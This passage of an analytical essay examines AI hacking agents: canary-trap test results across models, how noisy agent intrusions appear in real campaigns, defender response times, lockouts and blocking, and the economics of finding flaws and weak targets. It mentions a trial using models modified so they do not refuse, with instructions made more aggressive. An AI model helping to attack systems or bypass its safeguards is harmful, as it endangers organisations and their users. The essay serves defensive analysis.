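| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
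| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | none |

For five of the six models, the median time to the first touch was under five minutes. The sixth, GPT-6 Astra, took about three times as long as the next slowest and never reached an objective. The table doesn't show whether it acted more cautiously, ran more slowly or spent the time on other actions.

Most of the differences in success are too small to rank the models. Even Astra, which had no successes in ten runs, may be no worse at this task than the models that succeeded once or twice. GLM-5.3 stands out more clearly because it had five of the 11 total successes and ran only nine times.

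Tracebit let the agents continue after they first touched a canary, so the fall from 97% to 19% came from the traps themselves, which misled the agents or used up their time. In the model, the traps lowered p. The alerts could have raised d, but Tracebit didn't test what would happen if someone acted on them.

If the defender did not respond to the alerts, an attacker could make up for the traps by retrying. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in 20% of its runs. If that is its true rate and the runs are independent, ten runs would give an 89% chance of at least one success. If the defender shut the agent out after its first failed run, the chance would stay at 20%. Stopping the agent during the first run, soon after it touched a canary, could lower the chance further.

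The time available to respond after the first alert differed a lot between models. A responder who needed 30 minutes would have been too late to stop GPT-5.6 Cyber's one success and at least one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's two. For GLM-5.3, the median success came about 45 minutes after the median first touch, so the same responder would often have been in time.

Tracebit sells canaries, and its staff placed them in an environment they had built. A company with fewer canaries, or with canaries far from anything an agent would search, should expect fewer alerts. Because the agents started with a foothold, the test also doesn't show how often canaries would catch an attacker who is still trying to get in. Even so, the difference between 58 of 60 and 11 of 59 is too large to be due to chance.

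### Traces in real intrusions

Investigators of real attacks have also found that these agents are conspicuous. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with its incident-response business Mandiant, covers intrusions in which attackers used ARTEX and similar programs. Tracebit summarises several of these intrusions. In one, an agent that already had access to a web application's database produced 240 log events while trying to run commands on the server. In another, an agent listed more than 110,000 entries from the directory of users and machines on a company's network. In a third, over 1,300 of the company's own users received emails that an agent had sent through an application's built-in notifications.

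Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes agents running more than 270 commands in an hour. The agents also left behind some of ARTEX's internal task identifiers, which gave investigators another sign to look for. The October espionage campaign was faster, at more than 1,500 commands an hour according to bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026). The article puts that at over 37 times the human pace, which implies about 40 commands an hour for a person.

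More activity gives a defender more chances to notice an attack. If each command had an independent 0.5% chance of raising an alert, a person who entered 40 commands in an hour would raise at least one alert 18% of the time, and an agent that entered 270 would do so 74% of the time. Alerts on real commands aren't independent, and some commands are much more suspicious than others, but entering more commands probably still makes detection more likely.

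The evidence comes from intrusions that someone discovered, so it may exaggerate how noisy agents usually are. Noisy agents can also succeed. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's view that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces even when they succeed.

Some attackers also need few failed attempts against the final victim. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX to speed up a supply-chain attack involving ConnectWise, which makes software for IT service firms. The group could then misuse application credentials in the Microsoft 365 accounts of many organisations. Counting failed attempts would not reveal a login with a working credential. A canary still could,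 if the intruder then searched the account.

Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a different kind of attacker, Storm-3358, which wanted money and began attacking financial organisations in October. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, reported that the group combined ARTEX with ordinary automated scanning. This combination should produce many failed attempts, at least at first. By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) listed six groups that had used ARTEX, mainly to speed up work they already did, such as exploring networks and attacking passwords and websites.

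### Is an early alert early enough?

Security specialists broadly agree that these agents are noisy, but they disagree about how much that helps defenders. Tracebit argues that a canary alert gives a responder one clear place to start, because it identifies the account that touched the decoy. The 240 log events in Google's case would have been mixed with all the other events from that hour, and someone would have had to pick them out while the attack continued.

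Google's objection, as Tracebit reports it, is that detecting an attack in time achieves little if the attacker still reaches the goal. Cisco Talos likewise warns that agents can move too fast for people to identify the attack, assess it and react. The time available has varied widely between cases:

| Case | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Google's fastest case, from a first compromised account to deep access | 15 minutes |
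| Some intrusions in the FBI's alert, from initial targeting to privileged access | under 3 hours |
| Another Google case, from a first compromised account to deep access | about 4 hours |
| Successful break-ins at online shops in the Cairn campaign | typically about 23 hours |

The cases start and end at different points, so the table doesn't rank the attackers by speed. But a security team able to respond within an hour would be too late for some of these attacks and would have most of a day to spare in others.

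More autonomous attacks aren't necessarily faster. Vectra AI's *Five AI attacks the same three blind spots* compares five cases, and the two in which nobody directed the individual steps were the slowest, at 4 to 4.5 days. In the fastest, a person with AI help gained administrator rights in under ten minutes. Vectra AI, which sells attack-detection products, concludes that the time depends on how precisely the attacker defined the goal. Five cases are too few to establish that, but they are a reason not to assume that every agent will finish within minutes.

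Defenders often take far longer than that to notice an intruder. Mandiant found that intruders in its 2025 cases went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It attributes the rise largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean IT workers who took jobs under false pretences. Those intruders want to stay hidden, so the median may be a poor guide to how soon a company would notice a noisy agent. But a company that takes even one day to notice will be too late to stop most of the attacks in the table.

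Someone must also be able to act on an alert. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) cites an NBC News report that emergency response firms had turned away some organisations that asked for help with a breach.

In the model, d is the chance that the defender shuts the attacker out, so an alert that nobody acts on does not raise it. Suppose that 20% of failed runs raise an alert, but the security team acts in time on only one alert in ten. Then d is 2%, and an attacker with a 5% success rate has a 72% chance of getting in eventually. If the team acted in time on every alert, the chance would be 21%.

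Software can close that gap by responding at once, for example by suspending an account as soon as it touches a canary. This is risky for ordinary alerts, because most unusual activity is innocent and the software would keep suspending employees. It is much safer with canaries, which employees have no reason to touch. In Tracebit's test, suspending accounts at the first touch would probably have stopped most of the 11 successful runs, because for every model that succeeded, the median time to touch a canary was well below the median time to reach the objective.

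Other barriers work even if nobody notices the attack. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ransomware attack in which agents did in under 10 hours what would normally take people about two weeks. Fidelis Security adds that one attempt to set up lasting access failed because the change needed approval from a second human reviewer. This rule blocked one route without anyone having to act faster than the agents, but it was no substitute for a response, because the attack succeeded in other ways.

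### Rate limits, lockouts and blocks

A lockout stops the attacker after a set number of failures. If each try has a 5% chance of success and the system locks after five failures, the attacker has a 23% chance of getting in. This is about as effective as having a 20% chance of catching each failure, and it doesn't depend on anyone reading an alert. However, a lockout on one login page doesn't protect a forgotten control panel elsewhere in the same company. Anyone can also trigger a lockout deliberately to keep real users out.

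A rate limit caps the number of tries in a period rather than in total. On its own, it delays success without making it less likely. At a 5% success rate, an attacker needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of success, which takes 59 days at one run a day. That gives the defender about two months to notice the attempts or fix the flaw. The limit does much less against a wide-net attack, because an attacker with 59 targets can still make 59 runs a day, one against each.

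Blocking a source after suspicious behaviour is closest to d in the model. In TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, Justin Elze argues that defenders have become too reluctant to block sources. He writes that security teams used to talk more about blocking those that repeatedly scanned or attacked an application, but that many came to accept such probing as background noise.

Elze acknowledges that they had reasons not to block. Blocking was a nuisance to operate, attackers' addresses changed, many users could share one address, and a visitor's country was a poor guide to their intentions. When attackers are rare, a blocking rule can also stop more customers than attackers. Suppose a shop has 100,000 visitors a day, ten of which are hacking agents, and its rule catches 90% of the agents and wrongly blocks 0.1% of customers. Each day it would block nine agents and about 100 customers.

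Ignoring probes may have been sensible when most came from simple scanners that moved on after a failure. Elze argues that language models have changed this because they make it easy to follow up on each unusual response. A failed request can now help the agent choose the next one, so p may rise over a series of attempts. If so, the model's constant p understates the danger of tolerating probes. The break-in through a medical-imaging application followed a day of failed attempts and shows how much an attacker can gain when nobody shuts them out.

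Elze gives no figures for how many companies tolerate probing or how many break-ins earlier blocking would have prevented. He also acknowledges that repeating a mistaken assumption doesn't make an agent more accurate, and that a model can use many tokens pursuing a false lead.

He thinks that bug bounties, which pay outside researchers to report flaws, helped make noisy testing seem normal. Bounty platforms have rules against it, and Intigriti's *Aggressive scanning in bug bounty and how to avoid it* warns that researchers who repeatedly break them may have their reports invalidated or lose access to the platform. But these penalties deter only people who want to stay on the platform, and a company that sees heavy scanning may not know whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal.

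Elze proposes that companies state which systems allow automated testing, how many requests researchers may send at once or in a given time, and who can approve exceptions. A company could then block any source that exceeds the limit, with less risk of blocking an authorised researcher. An attacker could also stay within the limit, but at ten requests a minute, a run that needs 1,000 requests would take at least 100 minutes, giving the company more time to respond.

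## Can attackers run out of weak targets?

When one company shuts an attacker out, the attacker can move on to another, as long as weak targets remain. But agents breach the easiest targets first, so the ones left are harder on average.

Suppose an attacker has a list of 1,200 sites. The agents can breach 10% of them, and each run at one of those sites succeeds with probability p = 50%. They can never breach the rest. Each run costs $4. The attacker makes one run at every site, then another at every site not yet breached, and so on.

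| Pass | Runs | Total cost | Breaches | Cost per breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | $4,800 | 60 | $80 |
| 2 | 1,140 | $4,560 | 30 | $152 |
| 3 | 1,110 | $4,440 | 15 | $296 |

In the third pass, 1,080 of the 1,110 runs target sites that the agents can never breach. If a breach is worth $200, the attacker should stop after two passes, although 30 weak sites remain. All three passes together cost an average of $131 per breach, which looks profitable, but the third pass loses money.

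The attacker doesn't know beforehand how many sites are weak, but can estimate the number from how quickly the yield falls. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* applies this method to software flaws. If two equal passes find *a* and then *b* new weak sites, the estimated number at the start is *a*² / (*a* − *b*). In this example, the estimate is 60² / (60 − 30) = 120, which is correct.

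When the second pass finds almost as many flaws as the first, a small change in its count can greatly change the estimated total. In an invented example from HackerOne, an AI system finds 800 flaws in the first pass and 720 more in the second, which implies 8,000 in total. If the second pass had found 760, which could easily happen by chance, the estimate would be 16,000.

The formula also assumes that all weak targets are equally hard to breach. Suppose the agents had a 90% success rate on 60 of the weak sites and 10% on the other 60. The first pass would still breach 60 sites, but the second would breach only about 11, and the formula would give 73 weak sites instead of 120.

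### The rising price of new flaws

Software flaws become scarce in a similar way. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and check for crashes. They tested almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. To estimate the effect of adding machines, they treated running one machine for twice as long as equivalent to running two machines.

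With 512 machines instead of one, the time needed to find a set of known flaws fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. But within a fixed time, each doubling of the number of machines added only about the same number of new flaws, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of new flaws. In the paper's hypothetical example, Google finds five new critical bugs by using 100 times its usual number of machines for a month. An attacker who then ran the same fuzzer on 100 times as many machines as Google used that month would find five more at best.

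If each input has probability pᵢ of revealing flaw i, the formula for repeated runs gives the expected number of flaws found after n inputs as the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all the flaws. The fuzzer will probably miss flaw i while n is far below 1/pᵢ, and will almost certainly have found it once n is far above 1/pᵢ. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each doubling of n adds roughly one flaw to the expected total.

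This result holds only if the fuzzer and the time allowed stay the same and the flaws range from a few easy ones to a great many very rare ones. It fails if only one flaw remains or all flaws are equally hard to find. Böhme and Falk assumed that machines share useful inputs instantly and without overhead, so the computing power needed in practice would be higher. Several practitioners pointed out to them that a better fuzzer can also find rare flaws with a fraction of the computing power.

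### Do language-model agents follow the same pattern?

The closest match is IBM's *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that turns past security fixes into rules for finding suspicious code. A language model then inspects that code. Ten identical scans of one codebase produced between 125 and 147 findings each, and 243 different findings across all ten.

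| Scans | Different findings so far | New findings per additional scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 136 | – |
| 3 | 184 | 24 |
| 5 | 208 | 12 |
| 10 | 243 | 7 |

This works out to 30 to 35 new findings per doubling of the number of scans, very close to Böhme and Falk's rule. But the findings were unconfirmed, and false ones may account for much of the later growth. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models scanned the same JavaScript code five times. Of the known flaws they found, 85% turned up in all five scans. Of their other reports, 14% turned up in all five and half appeared only once.

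Snyk's known flaws came from its own conventional scanner, so they may be unusually easy to find. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) counted only flaws that had passed a review. On average, one run found 68% to 91% of what two runs of the same model found together, so the second run added 10% to 47% to the first run's total. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models on 95 known flaws, found that repeated scanning helped more consistently than the other design choices it tried.

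Some flaws cannot be found by repeating a scan. Developers later disclosed 21 flaws in the code that Wu and colleagues had scanned. For 16 of them, the system's rules and filters had never passed the relevant code to the model, so repeating the scan would not have found them.

The largest dataset suggests a gentler decline. Cantina's *What we learned hunting for bugs in over 1500 codebases with AI* covers 1,610 runs of its bug-finding agent. The number of findings grew roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the 0.54, so doubling the findings took about 3.6 times as much computing. If the first ten findings cost $100, the next ten would cost about $260. Under Böhme and Falk's rule, the cost would eventually rise much faster.

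Cantina sells the agent, and an automatic check rather than a person confirmed the findings. The figures also describe progress within single runs, many of which may have ended before the agent had examined all the code. In 74% of the longer audits, the agent was still finding flaws at a good rate when the audit stopped, while in 24% its findings had levelled off. Cantina acknowledges that levelling off can mean either that few flaws remain or that the agent can't find those that are left.

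Switching models can show which it is. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test by the security company Echo in which three models searched the same three open-source projects. Of 121 potential flaws, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three. Code that one model has searched thoroughly may therefore still contain many flaws that another could find.

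Additional runs find less and less in all these studies, but the rate of decline differs. None covers enough doublings to show whether the effort needed to find each new flaw eventually rises exponentially for agents, as it does for fuzzers.

### A hundred agents against one person

In September 2026, the developer Shankar tested how many weak targets one person might offer. In *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me* (Shankar, 2026), he told about 100 agents to break into any of his own online accounts, giving them little more than his name. The agents ran on three freely available models that other people had altered not to refuse.

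In five hours, the agents got into five accounts. They reached three through flaws in old projects Shankar had built, and two by guessing passwords. They did not get into his email, password manager or bank, the accounts he considers most important, and they found no new flaws in other companies' products. They claimed to have found six software flaws, but Shankar judged three of them unconvincing or of no real effect.

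The trial shows that an attacker with freely available models could do this in an afternoon, at least to one person. Shankar could also confirm the break-ins himself, which investigators of real campaigns often can't do. But a single trial is little evidence of how often the same attack would work on other people. Shankar says he may be an exception because he has left a trail of home-made websites online, which most people haven't. He also made his instructions more aggressive when the agents seemed too cautious, and used another model to pick out runs worth his attention. The trial didn't compare the agents with an ordinary scanner or a human attacker, so it can't show how much the agents added.

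The failures are also hard to interpret. If all 100 agents had independently tried Shankar's bank account and failed, success rates up to about 3% per run would still be plausible. The agents chose their own targets, and far fewer than 100 may have tried it. Repeating the trial after he had fixed the weaknesses would show whether the agents had found most of the easy ways in or only the first few.

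### What refills the supply

New code brings new flaws, even in a very heavily tested component like V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google uses to check code newly added to V8. From April to September 2026, an AI system that runs once a day found 45 vulnerabilities and a fuzzer found 37. Groß puts the overlap between their findings at 25% or about 60%, depending on the method. Unlike Google, many companies don't look for such flaws every day.

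Long before AI could search code for flaws, researchers disagreed about whether old code runs out of them. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) recounts that Ozment and Schechter followed the operating system OpenBSD for 7.5 years and found that reports of flaws in its original code became less frequent. Rescorla studied two web servers and found that flaws were discovered at a roughly steady rate, which suggested that fixing them barely reduced the number left. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's record in finding software flaws, still calls the question open.

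Attackers can also try newly published flaws on everyone who hasn't installed the fix. According to *SoK*, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, while the time from report to fix has not changed noticeably. If a company takes a month to fix each flaw, and the number of relevant flaws it learns of rises from ten to 20 a month, the number open at any time also rises from about ten to about 20. The danger has probably grown less than the number of flaws. TechSpot reports that the count for Linux rose from about 500 per release to more than 1,500, but that most of these flaws are minor or affect obsolete parts.

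Better models can find more weaknesses in software that seemed to have few left. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 helped Mozilla's developers find and fix 22 security bugs in Firefox, and that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 more. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), who maintains the program-analysis tool radare2, writes that he had fixed every bug found with OpenAI's system when Anthropic's scanner sent him 372 more reports. He found none of them to be false. The scanner also used different instructions and testing equipment, so the change of model may not explain all of the additional reports.

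A better model can also exploit known flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits from a set of Firefox flaws, while Opus 4.6 had built only two from the same set. In the invented example, a new model might therefore breach some of the 1,080 sites that the old one could never breach.

Another source of weak targets is software that attackers used to ignore. Elze argues in a TrustedSec article that attackers preferred flaws in widely used products because one exploit would work on thousands of victims. A company's own web application, or an old system it had forgotten, was rarely worth hours of a skilled person's time. "Limited attacker attention was never a control," he writes. Agents can examine these systems with much less skilled human time. Elze gives no figures for how many such systems are weak, but Shankar's old projects fit his description well.

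### What drains it

A single fix can protect every computer that installs it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a mass search for flaws in Linux that would let someone with limited access to a machine take full control. AI agents confirmed 948 such flaws and wrote a patch for each, at a total cost of $1.2 million, or just under $1,300 per flaw.

A patch protects users only if it is correct and installed. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models to repair six serious and complex flaws under various conditions. The models seldom produced a complete repair. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, and sometimes changed how the program behaved. Results on six difficult flaws are a poor guide to how well models repair the average one. Still, a bad patch is dangerous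 because it can make developers believe the flaw is fixed. Even a good patch can briefly help attackers, who can learn about the flaw from it and attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

Rival attackers use up some targets but not others. A thief who empties a smart contract leaves nothing for the next thief, but several attackers can copy the same customer database. Rivals who find the same secret flaw can also give it away if defenders catch them using it. This may happen slowly. *SoK* cites an estimate that other people rediscover 5.7% of privately held flaws each year, and at that rate half would still be secret after about 12 years. The rate could be much higher now that attackers and defenders can search the same code with the same models.

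Defenders can take advantage of this by running the agents on their own copies first. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes how more than 250 people across the company used its latest models to find and fix flaws in its systems.

Suppose a defender scans a system ten times and fixes everything the agent finds. If the agent finds a particular flaw in 30% of scans, there is a 3% chance that all ten miss it. If it finds the flaw in 1% of scans, that chance is 90%, but an attacker who runs the same agent once is also very unlikely to find it. If the agent finds a flaw with probability r in each run, the chance that ten scans miss it and one attacker's run finds it is r(1 − r)¹⁰, which is at most about 3.5%.

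Ten scans therefore give good protection against a wide-net attacker who makes one run per target. They give much less protection against an attacker who makes 300 runs at the same system. If a flaw that each run has a 1% chance of finding was still there, that attacker would have a 95% chance of finding it. The calculation assumes that both sides use equally capable agents with the same blind spots. Echo's results suggest that a defender should scan with several different models.

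### Who runs out first?

A wide-net attacker is more likely to face rising costs than to run out of targets. The NorForge campaign covered about 1,200 shops, a tiny share of those online, so its operator could have moved on to others. Even an attacker confined to one list can wait for new weak targets to appear on it.

Suppose that 12 of the 1,200 sites in the invented example become weak each month, and that owners repair a site only after a breach. An attacker who tries every site once a month will eventually settle at 12 breaches a month, at a cost of $400 each. If the attacker tries every three months instead, each pass will produce 36 breaches, at a cost of $133 each. If a breach is worth $200, only the slower schedule makes money. The limited supply of weak sites makes attacks less frequent but doesn't end them.

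Wide-net attackers can run short of targets if they need a rare kind. GPT-5's search of 2,849 smart contracts found only two it could exploit, and a second pass could have found only what the first had missed. For ordinary websites and company networks, the supply seems far too large for this to matter soon. That could change if most owners scanned their systems regularly and installed fixes quickly, but *SoK* reports unchanged repair times, so there is little sign of this so far.

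Exhaustion is a much more serious problem for an attacker who wants one particular target. If a bank has fixed every flaw that the available agents can find, the attacker must wait for a new flaw or a better model. Suppose the bank is vulnerable four times a year, for three days each time, and a run on one of those days has a 50% chance of success. A single run on a random day succeeds less than 2% of the time. Daily runs would give the attacker an 88% chance of succeeding at least once during each three-day opening. At $4 each, a year of daily runs would cost only $1,460, but on about 350 days there would be nothing to exploit, and every run would give the bank another chance to notice the attacker.
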